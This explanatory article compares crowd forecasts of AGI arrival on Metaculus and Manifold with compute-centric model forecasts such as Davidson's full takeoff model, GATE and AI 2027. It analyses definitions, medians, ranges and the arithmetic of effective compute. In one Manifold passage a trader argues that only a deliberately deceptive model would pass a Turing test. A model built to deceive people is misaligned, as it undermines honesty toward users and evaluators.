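# Crowd and model forecasts of AGI dates in 2024 and 2025: how far they agreed, and why

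## What do these forecasts put a date on?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can do. It has no agreed definition more exact than that, but many of the dates forecasters gave for it in 2024 and 2025 fell in the late 2020s and early 2030s. Some of these were crowd forecasts, which pool the judgements of many people on a website. The main ones came from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and Manifold, a prediction market. Researchers also compute model forecasts from explicit quantities, such as the growth of computing power or the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, draws on two such models for a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

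Two people who both say "2030" may have different events in mind. They may also mean different things by naming a single year.

### How a crowd arrives at one number

Anyone with an account can answer a question on Metaculus. For questions about when something will happen, each forecaster enters a probability distribution over dates as a mix of up to five curves. Metaculus combines these distributions into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and displays the 25th and 75th percentiles alongside it.

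The platform gives newer forecasts much more weight than older ones. It ranks everyone's latest forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 1,900 standing forecasts, the newest sixty or so carry half the total weight. A large headcount therefore matters less than it seems to, and the community date can move quickly when a fairly small group of active users changes its mind.

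Metaculus forecasters stake no money. They compete for accuracy scores, medals and some cash prizes, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. But Metaculus scores forecasts only when a question resolves, and the harder of its two main AGI questions was still open in December 2026. Any track record that question's forecasters have therefore comes from other subjects.

Manifold users buy and sell shares with mana, the site's play money. A YES share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so Manifold reads a price of 0.75 mana as a probability of 75%. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* defends this reading by arguing that traders could easily profit from any other price. People who thought the event more likely than the price implied would buy shares until the price rose to match. But play money is a weaker incentive than cash, and a trader who thinks the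 market for 2040 is wrong may wait many years for the payout. Manifold cites evidence that play-money markets still forecast well, and it has lent users back part of their open bets so that slow markets tie up less of their mana.

A market's price gives the probability that AGI arrives before a given year. Finding the median date requires comparing markets for successive years. If "AGI before 2030" trades at 46% and "AGI before 2031" at 52%, the median falls in 2030. Some Manifold markets instead display an "expected" year, which is a probability-weighted average. Even a modest chance of a very late arrival makes that average later, so it shouldn't be compared directly with a median.

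### The questions the crowds answered

The easier Metaculus question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) (the "weakly general AI question"). It requires a single system to pass four tests. The first is a Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The second uses Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes some common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, the system must work out that "it" means the trophy. The third test is to reach a set score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The fourth is to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game that was hard for learning algorithms for years because its rewards are so rare.

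The Turing test is the kind a machine would have to pass to win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award from a long-running chatbot contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues that this test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the machine fail.

The harder question, the "general AI question", is Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Its full criteria also appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a parallel market that resolves the same way:

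- A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files. The judges have instructions to ask questions that favour the human participants and to unmask the machine.
- Robotic assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent kit, from instructions that a person could read.
- At least 75% accuracy in every subject, and 90% on average, on MMLU, a large set of exam questions across many fields.
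- Correct first attempts on at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises.

A single system has to pass all four tests, and a bundle of specialist programs doesn't count. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for instance, or report on its progress while it assembles the car. Nobody has to stage the assembly if the developers credibly and confidently state that their system could do it. A majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts can also settle the question. The date that counts is the day the public could first learn of the system.

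Manifold's yearly markets, such as *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, define AGI as AI that "can theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". Their text also mentions reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience, but it includes no test or score. In November 2025 a moderator tied the 2029 market to another one on the specific year of AGI. If that market resolves NO, the 2029 market does too, but if it resolves YES, "we dig into the nitty gritty".

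Taken literally, this standard is stricter than that of either Metaculus question, since "any intellectual task" covers nearly everything on both lists except the robot. In practice, traders are betting partly on what a moderator will accept. Manifold also has another AGI date question, *AGI When?*, which resolves on a high-quality adversarial Turing test alone.

### The milestones in the models

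The modellers mostly avoid the word AGI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, says in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that it has basically abandoned the term for precise work and defines narrower milestones instead.

The compute-centric models, chiefly GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, and Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, forecast when AI will automate all tasks. They measure progress in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. According to the AI Futures Project, the models split AI research and development into many tasks, then estimate how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating 100%. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of cognitive work to doing all of it, or more.

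Another group of forecasts uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than the AI. For example, an AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a person 15 minutes. An AI with a one-month time horizon can complete tasks that would take a person a month. A time horizon has to be stated with its success rate, because the same system has a longer horizon at 50% than at 80%.

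The milestone for *AI 2027* was the superhuman coder (SC). *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives an unusually precise definition of it. An AI company with an SC could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would on average finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Coding here includes implementing experiments, but not thinking them up or choosing which to run.

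In December 2025 the group moved to a new headline milestone, the automated coder (AC), which can replace a company's whole coding staff. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company with an AC would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AC has no thirtyfold speed requirement, and Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project in August 2026, calls SC "similar but somewhat stronger".

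Three more milestones go beyond coding. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) makes human AI researchers obsolete, including those who choose the experiments. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. TED-AI is the closest of the three to what people usually mean by AGI, and the AI Futures Project labels it "AGI" in its charts. It is also one of the less secure outputs of the group's model, because the model tracks progress in AI research and, as the group concedes, converts that into general ability only very roughly.

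None of the AI Futures Project's milestones requires a robot, and neither Metaculus question tests whether an AI can do an engineer's job. A company could have a superhuman coder that cannot assemble a model Ferrari, and a system could pass all four of Barnett's tests but still be a poor replacement for a programming team. Logically, the dates don't have to match, and the events don't have to come in a fixed order.

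The detailed terms also differ. Lifland and Jurkovic date the moment when the leading company has an SC internally, whereas the Metaculus date is that of a public announcement. They also assume no large catastrophes, serious supply chain disruptions, or slowdowns imposed by governments or the companies themselves. Later forecasts from the same group keep a version of this condition. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear on this point and decided to forecast progress as fast as is technically feasible. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The Metaculus criteria have no such clause, so forecasters there would have to include the delay if, for example, governments halted AI development for ten years.

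### Most likely year, median and range

A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution over dates, and a headline year is one way to summarise it. The table shows an invented distribution that a forecaster might have held in April 2025, with roughly the same shape as several published ones.

| Year in which the milestone arrives | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
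|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 10% | 13% |
| 2027 | 15% | 28% |
| 2028 | 11% | 39% |
| 2029 | 9% | 48% |
| 2030 | 7% | 55% |
| 2031–2034 | 15% | 70% |
| 2035–2039 | 8% | 78% |
| 2040–2050 | 8% | 86% |
| After 2050, or never | 14% | – |

The modal year is the single most likely one, here 2027. The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%, here some way into 2030. The median is later because the distribution is skewed. The milestone can't arrive before the forecast begins, but it can arrive very late, and those late possibilities make the median later without making any one late year likely. This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year, yet gives a 72% chance that it will end without the milestone.

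Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning that perhaps a fifth of possible futures would move at least as fast.

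The width of a forecast's range depends on how much of the probability it covers. The interquartile range runs from the 25th percentile to the 75th and holds the middle half of the probability. In the table it goes from late 2027 to about 2038. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and for the same distribution it goes from 2026 to after 2050. Metaculus reports the interquartile range and *AI 2027* reports the 80% interval, both as a pair of dates in brackets. In February 2025 Metaculus gave April 2030 for the general AI question, with October 2026 and April 2038 in brackets. Lifland and Jurkovic gave 2030 as Lifland's median for SC, with 2026 and "after 2050" in brackets. These ranges make the crowd look much more certain than Lifland, but most of that apparent difference could come from the choice of interval.

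Lifland's figure is also an all-things-considered forecast, a final judgement made after adjusting a model's output for what the model leaves out. The model alone gave earlier dates. "The *AI 2027* forecast" may therefore refer to any of three different numbers: the scenario's year, a model's median or an author's considered view.

Close medians are the easiest sign of agreement between a crowd and a model to check, but on their own they don't show much. The spread around the median matters too, because someone who puts 80% of the probability between 2028 and 2032 could share a median with the forecaster in the table and still have good reason to plan quite differently. The reasons behind the dates are harder to compare. Metaculus attributes the accuracy of crowds to individual biases that balance out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way", and that proviso applies just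 as well to a crowd and a model. If both reached 2030 from separate evidence, each forecast makes the other more believable, but they amount to little more than one forecast if the crowd got its date from reading the modellers or if both extended the same trend line.

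## What dates did Metaculus and Manifold give?

In 2024 and 2025, the Metaculus community's median date for general AI was earliest around the start of 2025, when it was spring 2030. By October 2025 the median had moved to 2033, where it stayed until about June 2026. By November 2026 it was back to April 2030. Manifold's traders also moved to later dates during 2025, though the site's display makes the move look larger than it probably was.

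These changes are small compared with an earlier one. In 2020, the median forecast date on the general AI question was about 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

### The Metaculus dates

Few sources record the forecasts from early 2024. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets*, last updated on 29 January 2024, found that markets and aggregators gave dates for human-level AI between 2031 and 2038. Part of that range comes from two Manifold markets with few bettors. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, a May 2024 paper, quotes a Metaculus median of 2032.

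The table gives medians, with interquartile ranges in brackets where they are known. Metaculus displays its current estimate without a date, so the dates in rows marked "about" are inferred from clues such as the news items and forecaster counts shown beside the estimate. One row comes from a dated copy of the Metaculus page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

| When | General AI question | Weakly general AI question | Source |
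|---|---|---|---|
| By May 2024 | 2032 | – | *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* |
| About January 2025 | 2031 (25% by 2027) | – | 80,000 Hours |
| About February 2025 | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026–Apr 2038) | – | Metaculus |
| About early 2025 | – | Feb 2027 (Nov 2025–Dec 2029) | Metaculus |
| About July 2025 | – | May 2027 (Dec 2025–May 2030) | Metaculus |
| About September 2025 | – | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026–May 2030) | Metaculus |
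| Mid-October 2025 | Oct 2033 | Aug 2027 (Mar 2026–Mar 2031) | Metaculus |
| End of October 2025 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028–Jun 2045) | Oct 2027 | Metaculus |
| About November 2025 | – | Nov 2027 | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | Apr 2033 | – | Longterm Wiki |
| About June 2026 | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029–Jun 2041) | Jun 2028 (Nov 2026–Mar 2032) | Metaculus |
| About summer 2026 | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028–Oct 2036) | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026–Nov 2029) | Metaculus |
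| After 10 November 2026 | Apr 2030 | – | Metaculus |

Differences of a month or two don't mean much. At another point in February 2025, the general AI median was mid-2030, with quartiles at December 2026 and March 2039, so the upper quartile could shift by almost a year within weeks.

The move from April 2030 to October 2033 is too large to dismiss that way, but some of it was automatic. Each month without AGI rules out the earliest part of a forecast, so the median of the rest moves later. In February 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive by October 2026. If that chance was spread evenly over the twenty months, about 10% of the total probability had been ruled out by mid-October 2025. A forecaster who had learned nothing else would then have moved their median to the old 55th percentile. Judging by the old quartiles, that was no later than about the end of 2031.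 The actual median was nearly two years later, so the active forecasters must also have changed their minds.

The weakly general AI question followed a different pattern. Its median was 22 months away in July 2025 and 24 months away in both November 2025 and June 2026. The forecast date moved back roughly a month for every month that passed, as it would if forecasters saw a steady monthly chance of success and learned only that it hadn't happened yet. The wait didn't shorten much until the summer of 2026, when it fell to little more than a year.

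Metaculus also asks how many months will separate the first weakly general AI from the first superintelligent AI. In the summer of 2026 the median answer was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the general AI date shown at the time. The same sum for late October 2025 gives July 2030, almost three years before the general AI date of June 2033. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, against some 1,900 for general AI. Still, many forecasters seem to expect superintelligence before a system that passes all four of Barnett's tests. The most likely reason is the model car test. 80,000 Hours considers the robotics test too strict, since robots lag behind other AI, and the rest of the definition too lax, since it requires neither long independent projects nor new scientific insight.

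The Metaculus date may partly reflect who answers, since 80,000 Hours suspects that its forecasters are unusually interested in AI. Other groups have given very different dates for the same definition. In 2022, 33 "superforecasters" with excellent records on political questions gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave roughly 28% by 2030 in 2023. In January 2025, Metaculus gave 25% by 2027. Selection can't explain the whole difference, because the 2022 group answered before ChatGPT and had already been wrong about the growth of training compute. But it is a reason not to treat the Metaculus date as the view of good forecasters in general.

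### Did Manifold move from 2028 to 2036?

In February 2025 Manifold's yearly markets gave a 14% chance of AGI before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. That puts the median in the first half of 2028, about two years ahead of Metaculus. Late in 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Manifold traders saw even odds of AGI arising before or after 2036. The two figures imply that the traders' median forecast moved about eight years later in less than a year.

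Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one of a yearly series of markets, had fallen to 5% by about April 2025. The creator of the series had deleted their account, and a commenter on Manifold asked traders whether the series should follow "AGI When?", the site's main Turing-test market.

The Information didn't name the market it cited, but "AGI When?" is the best candidate. It had about 1,100 traders, and its headline in early 2026 was "2036 expected". A small Manifold copy of the Metaculus general AI question, with 23 traders, also displayed 2036 at one point. Both markets display an average, which The Information seems to have taken for a median. The mistake is easy to make because "AGI When?" is described as a market for the community's *median* prediction. One trader added up the yearly probabilities on Manifold and got 62% for 2025 to 2029, although the headline was 2031. Another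 had to explain that the headline was a weighted sum.

An invented example shows how far apart the headline and the even-odds date can be. Suppose traders put 50% on the years 2026 to 2032, spread evenly, another 30% evenly on 2033 to 2045, and the last 20% on 2049. The headline would be 2036, but the even-odds date would be the end of 2032. Traders treat "2049" as "2049 or later", so the last option can strongly affect the headline. Moving 10 percentage points from 2029 to 2049 adds two years to it, even if nobody has changed their view of the next three years.

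The same market feeds the countdown clock on Manifold's *AI Forecasts* page, so there are several dated values for it:

| When | Where | Year displayed |
|---|---|---|
| About April 2025 | Manifold, market page | 2031 |
| About April 2025 | Manifold, countdown clock | 2030 |
| About May 2025 | Manifold, market page | 2034 |
| About autumn 2025 | Manifold, countdown clock | 2033 |
| Early 2026 | Manifold, market page | 2036 |
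| Early 2026 | Manifold, market page | 2038 |

The wording and the type of average are the same in every row, so forecasts did move later during 2025, as they did on Metaculus. The averages are not enough to calculate how far the median moved. It is also unclear whether the traders were changing their minds about AI. One sold a position in early 2026, arguing that AI companies keep their best models from passing as human, so no model would pass until somebody built a deliberately deceptive one, which would take years. Others doubted that anybody was planning to hold a test, apart from the one due in 2029 under a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. A trader with these worries could believe that AGI already existed and still bet on a late year.

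AI Impacts points out another problem with any market on when AGI will arrive. People who think AGI might kill everyone have little reason to bet on it, because they couldn't enjoy the winnings. If those people also tend to expect AGI early, prices for early years will be too low. This is less of a problem with play money than with cash, but I wouldn't assume it disappears.

Comparing a median with a mean can also make two forecasts seem to agree more than they do. A commenter on Manifold once wrote that the large gap between the two sites had closed, since both now gave 2030, "with different definitions though". The Metaculus date was a median and the Manifold date a mean. If Manifold's mean was 2030, its median was probably a year or more earlier, and some of the gap remained.

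### Bets on an announcement

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, take bets in real money. Their main AGI markets are on whether OpenAI will *announce* that it has AGI. In February 2025, traders put the chance of an announcement within the year at 24% on Kalshi and 27% on Polymarket. Manifold's traders at the time gave only a 14% chance that any developer would build AGI before 2026.

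So the prices implied that one company announcing AGI was more likely than any company at all building it. These prices are compatible, because a company can announce AGI without having it. For example, the clarified rules of a Manifold market on xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accept an official claim of AGI "according to xAI's own definition". A company could also have AGI and not announce it, or avoid using the word.

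The label "AGI" mattered to OpenAI partly because, under its agreement with Microsoft as reported at the time, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies had reportedly defined AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Anyone trading in the OpenAI market in early 2025 therefore had to consider contracts and publicity as well as what the next model could do.

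The probabilities also depend on how much time was left before the deadline. By October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that any major lab would claim AGI that year, with fewer than three months remaining. Prices for the following year allow a fairer comparison. The Information found that Kalshi and Polymarket prices implied an 11% to 15% chance of an OpenAI announcement in 2026, about half the chance they had implied in February for 2025. The drop could reflect the general shift to later dates, or a belief that OpenAI had become more careful about what it called AGI.

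### One date from many questions

A public dashboard combines AGI questions from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into a single estimate. The Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Nathan Young* page credits the forecaster with an AGI timelines dashboard of this kind. Combining the questions smooths out the jumps of individual markets, but the questions are about different events.

The average of AGI forecasts depends on which questions it includes. Around October 2025, the Metaculus median was October 2027 for weakly general AI, May 2029 for a long adversarial Turing test and June 2033 for general AI. These dates average to March 2030. Without the general AI question, the only one that involves a robot, the average is summer 2028. That is a shift of more than a year and a half without any change in the forecasts.

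Averaging the two dates also hides which forecast changed more. Between early 2025 and mid-October, the median date for general AI became three and a half years later, and the one for weakly general AI about six months later. An average of the two would have moved two years, which matches neither change. The widening gap between the dates is more informative, because it suggests that forecasters had grown more doubtful about the harder tests in particular.

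Forecasters can give different odds on questions that look like duplicates. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked about the wager between Kurzweil and Kapor, and around October 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass in time. On the question about a long, informed, adversarial Turing test, the median of May 2029 and upper quartile of October 2033 imply only about a 55% chance by the same deadline. Perhaps the forecasters thought the wager's test was much easier, or perhaps different people answered. A dashboard's date will depend on which of these questions it includes, and if it adds Kalshi's market, the date will also depend on OpenAI's choice of words.

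### The crowd in late 2026

After 10 November 2026, the Metaculus median for general AI was 15 April 2030, eleven days later than the February 2025 median. But the earlier forecast put general AI more than five years away, while the later one put it less than three and a half years away.

The spread also changed. The middle half of the probability covered eleven and a half years in early 2025 and almost seventeen by the end of October 2025. By the summer of 2026, the last point with published quartiles, it had shrunk to eight and a half years, from March 2028 to October 2036. The crowd no longer expected the very early dates, some of which had already passed, and considered it less likely that general AI would take until the 2040s. For weakly general AI, the summer median was September 2027, with a one in four chance that it would take until November 2029 or longer.

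*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review written early that year, placed the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s. It compared them with 2047, the median for "high-level machine intelligence" in the most recent large survey of AI researchers. Metaculus was at 2033 then and has since returned to 2030, even further from the researchers' median. However, the survey dates from 2023, and its respondents might well give earlier answers now.

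The return was also abrupt, with the general AI median moving 27 months earlier between about June and the summer reading. The number of forecasters stayed at about 1,900 over that period. Because Metaculus weights new forecasts heavily, a few dozen people could have produced most of the change.

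## How do compute-centric takeoff models reach a date?

Unlike crowd forecasts, which give dates without reasons, a compute-centric model calculates its date from stated inputs, so anyone who doubts the date can check which input led to it. These models assume that AI will be able to do every task once a developer trains it with enough effective compute. The date then depends on how much compute is enough and how quickly the largest training run grows.

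### The arithmetic

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. The numbers are so large that it is easier to count orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Effective compute is the budget for a training run multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the orders of magnitude of these three factors add.

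Suppose AGI needs ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest training run. If bigger budgets add 0.6 orders a year, better chips 0.1 and better algorithms 0.4, effective compute grows by 1.1 orders a year and reaches that level in about nine years. If algorithms add 0.5 instead, it gets there about nine months sooner. Each extra order that AGI requires delays it by about eleven months. Estimates of the requirement differ by far more than one order, so the choice of estimate can shift the date by years.

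### Davidson's full takeoff model

Tom Davidson built the full takeoff model at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he mainly wanted to estimate how long takeoff would last, counted from when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and the date of AGI was a by-product. Epoch AI wrote the code and built a website where visitors can change the inputs, which it introduced in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

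Each task counts in proportion to what people earned from it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include the mental part of manual jobs, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak, but not the physical repair. AI "could automate" a task if employers could profitably adapt to using AI for it within a year and there were enough chips to replace everyone who does the task.

The first input is the computation needed to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's best guess is 10³⁶ FLOP, about 11.5 orders of magnitude more than the largest training run at the time, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Google's language model PaLM. The guess builds on Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that compares AI training with the computation done by brains and other biological systems. Cotra's median was 10³⁵ FLOP for AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. The full version of Davidson's study,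 *Takeoff speeds report*, adds one order of magnitude because AGI should be harder to build than that.

The next input is the compute gap between 20% and 100% automation. Davidson puts it at four orders of magnitude, which means AI could perform a fifth of cognitive tasks at 10³² FLOP, but considers anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies five orders of magnitude. A comparison of human brains gives a smaller gap of about two. A 10% larger brain goes with roughly five more IQ points, so a tenfold increase would add 120 points if the same relation held, though Davidson calls this extrapolating "heroically".

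The model sets investment by a rule of thumb. Spending grows at its old pace until AI can automate about 6% of tasks, when investors "wake up". The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a cap. Total spending on AI chips doubles every three years, and research inputs grow by about 17% a year for hardware and 25% for software. Davidson based some of these rates on wartime munitions production and American space research, and calls the model's treatment of investment "hacky".

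Finally, AI speeds up AI research. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a page on the model's website, the model uses one type of production formula for goods and services, hardware research and software research, combining capital, human labour and computation. If AI takes over half of the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it, so progress at least doubles. With unlimited AI labour, it could rise eightfold. At Davidson's best-guess settings, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Output stays below the upper figure because some tasks still need people, machines or experiments. The model's best-guess takeoff lasts about five years with this loop and about 12 without it.

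Because of the loop, a wider gap brings AGI sooner if the requirement for AGI stays the same, since AI that can help with research arrives earlier. This result depends on changing the gap while holding the model's other inputs fixed. In reality, whatever slows takeoff, such as the difficulty of fitting AI into existing jobs, might also slow AI research, in which case a slow takeoff could go with a late date.

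### Research with diminishing returns

Software and hardware don't improve at a fixed rate in these models. Davidson makes progress depend on all the research done so far:

g(S) = r × g(R)

- S is software efficiency, the number of 2020 FLOP that one FLOP is now worth.
- R is the total research input to date.
- g stands for the yearly growth rate of whatever follows in brackets.
- r is the return to research, the number of times S doubles when R doubles.

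Davidson estimates from historical data that r is about 1.25 for software and about 5 for hardware, where FLOP per dollar replaces S. Returns diminish because R is a running total. A laboratory with a constant staff adds the same amount to R every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Extra money also takes time to have an effect. If growth in yearly hardware spending jumped from 5% to 17%, the total would take about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year.

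The loop can overcome these diminishing returns. Once AI does all the research, the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run rises in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(1 − 1/r), so growth speeds up when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Davidson's value of 1.25 is only slightly above 1, and he describes the historical data on software progress as massively uncertain. He thinks runaway growth is more likely than not, unless slow experiments prevent it. *AI 2027* later reused this law in its own model.

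In March 2025 Epoch AI published a model of its own in *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Its research law has the same ancestry, but takes money as the input:

g(S) = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

- S is software efficiency again, now relative to the start of 2025.
- I is the money spent on software research per year.
- θ is a constant that makes the law match the current rate of progress.
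- φ sets how much harder progress becomes as software improves.
- λ sets how much extra spending helps. Below 1, doubling the budget less than doubles the rate of progress.

Hardware follows the same law with different constants. Davidson's formula is the special case in which λ is 1 and φ is 1/r, although his full model also includes a penalty for too many researchers working at once.

For software, GATE sets φ = 0.32 and λ = 0.14 and assumes that efficiency grows 70% a year on a budget of $5 billion. Once software is ten times as efficient, the same budget produces only about 34% growth a year. Getting back to 70% would take roughly 190 times as much money. GATE also slows progress as software approaches a ceiling, by default 10,000 times the 2025 level.

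Davidson's model splits AI research into tasks, which is how the AI Futures Project describes all these models. GATE instead splits the labour of the whole economy into tasks, and its only input to research is money. In GATE, AI speeds up AI progress by making the world richer.

### How GATE chooses investment

GATE replaces Davidson's rules of thumb with an imaginary planner who runs the world economy. Every year the planner divides output between consumption, AI chips, hardware research, software research and all other capital. The planner also divides the available computation between training new AI and running what exists. The aim is to make this sum, taken over all future time t, as large as possible:

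∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person at time t, β is the rate at which future consumption loses value (5% a year by default), and n is population growth (0.25%). η (1.45 by default) sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. Each dollar spent on chips is a dollar not consumed today, so the planner invests only as long as the later gains are worth more. No formula gives the solution directly, so the program starts with a guess at every year's decisions and adjusts them until the sum stops rising.

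A planner who expects AI to do all work would want to build chips at once. GATE prevents this by raising the price of chips when they are bought quickly. With the default settings, buying chips equal to 10% of the existing stock within a year costs about a third more than the normal price, and buying as many as already exist costs ten times the normal price. Chips also wear out or fail at a rate of 30% a year.

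Below a threshold of computation, AI does only the small share of tasks that it does already. Between that threshold and the amount needed for full automation, each tenfold increase in computation automates an equal share of the other tasks. If the gap is five orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase would automate a fifth of them. An AI system can partly make up for a smaller training run by using more computation when it runs. By default, the limit is 100,000 times more computation at run time, which is worth about 300 times more in training.

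AI that can do a task then supplies "digital workers" for it. Output rises, though the tasks that still need people limit the increase, and the planner can spend part of the gain on more chips. Ryan Greenblatt, who spent about three hours reviewing GATE for Epoch AI, thought it was better than earlier models at handling how the money AI earns pays for new chip factories.

The planner makes the investment path less arbitrary, but also less like how companies invest. Unlike real investors, the planner by default knows exactly how much computation full automation will take and counts every benefit of research, including those that would go to a company's competitors. *GATE* acknowledges that this could substantially overstate how fast the economy develops, and offers optional settings that make the planner uncertain or short-sighted. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data, which might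 make its dates too early as well. But it also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which probably makes its economic growth too slow.

### The dates and what moved them

| Model and settings | Date of AGI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Full takeoff model, requirement 10³³ FLOP, gap of 3 orders | 2038 | Davidson |
| Requirement 10³⁶, gap of 4 (best guess) | 2044 | Davidson |
| Best guess, with longer thinking in place of some training | about 2039 | Davidson |
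| Requirement 10³⁹, gap of 6 | 2050 | Davidson |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 2043 | Davidson |
| The same, with a median requirement of 10³¹ | 2033 | Davidson |
| Davidson's original settings, as reported in 2025 | 2040 | AI Futures Project |
| Full takeoff model with newer data | late 2020s or early 2030s | AI Futures Project |
| GATE, median settings | 2034 | AI Futures Project |

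These dates are for slightly different things. Davidson's are for all cognitive work. GATE doesn't distinguish mental from manual tasks, so in principle its date is for all work. The full takeoff model has no single official date, as its website gives a median of 2045 while Davidson's report gives 2043. The AI Futures Project's 2040 is closest to the best guess with longer thinking, in which the AI might, for example, write a hundred answers and choose the best.

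The re-run with newer data comes from the AI Futures Project's December 2025 description of earlier models. It says computation and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson expected, but doesn't give the new values. Rough arithmetic shows whether those two causes are enough to explain the re-run's result.

Davidson's best guess has effective compute growing by 11.5 orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2044, an average of about 0.5 a year. Actual growth was soon twice as fast. PaLM came out in April 2022. *GATE* estimates that Gemini Ultra, which Google announced twenty months later, took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 17 times as much as PaLM. Larger training runs alone therefore added 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

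Algorithms add to this. By most measurements, algorithmic efficiency doubled every one to two years, but Davidson cautiously assumed a doubling every two and a half years for the kind of training that leads to AGI, or 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. GATE's starting rate of 70% means a doubling every year, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. Hardware contributed little to the change, since GATE's chips improve at about the pace Bio Anchors assumed.

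Larger training runs and better algorithms together increase effective compute by one order of magnitude a year. If algorithms had doubled in efficiency four times since 2020, Gemini Ultra's training was equivalent to about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms, nine orders of magnitude short of Davidson's requirement. At that rate, the gap closes in late 2032. Davidson thinks that letting models reason for longer could save one to three orders of magnitude, which would move the date to between late 2029 and late 2031. The newer data can therefore explain the re-run without any change to the requirement for AGI.

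Faster algorithms probably explain the smaller part of the re-run's earlier AGI date. Davidson had estimated that a less cautious assumption about algorithms would bring AGI forward by two to five years, but the re-run brought it forward by at least about seven.

These models are weakest on the cost of the last few orders of magnitude of compute. At GATE's prices and its current rate of hardware progress, the run in late 2032 would need around $14 trillion worth of chips running for a year, which is more than a tenth of current annual world output. If longer thinking saves the full three orders of magnitude, the cost falls to about $250 billion. Because budgets can't keep growing as fast as they did in 2022 and 2023, the early dates depend on AI making up for a smaller training run or on its help with research arriving in time.

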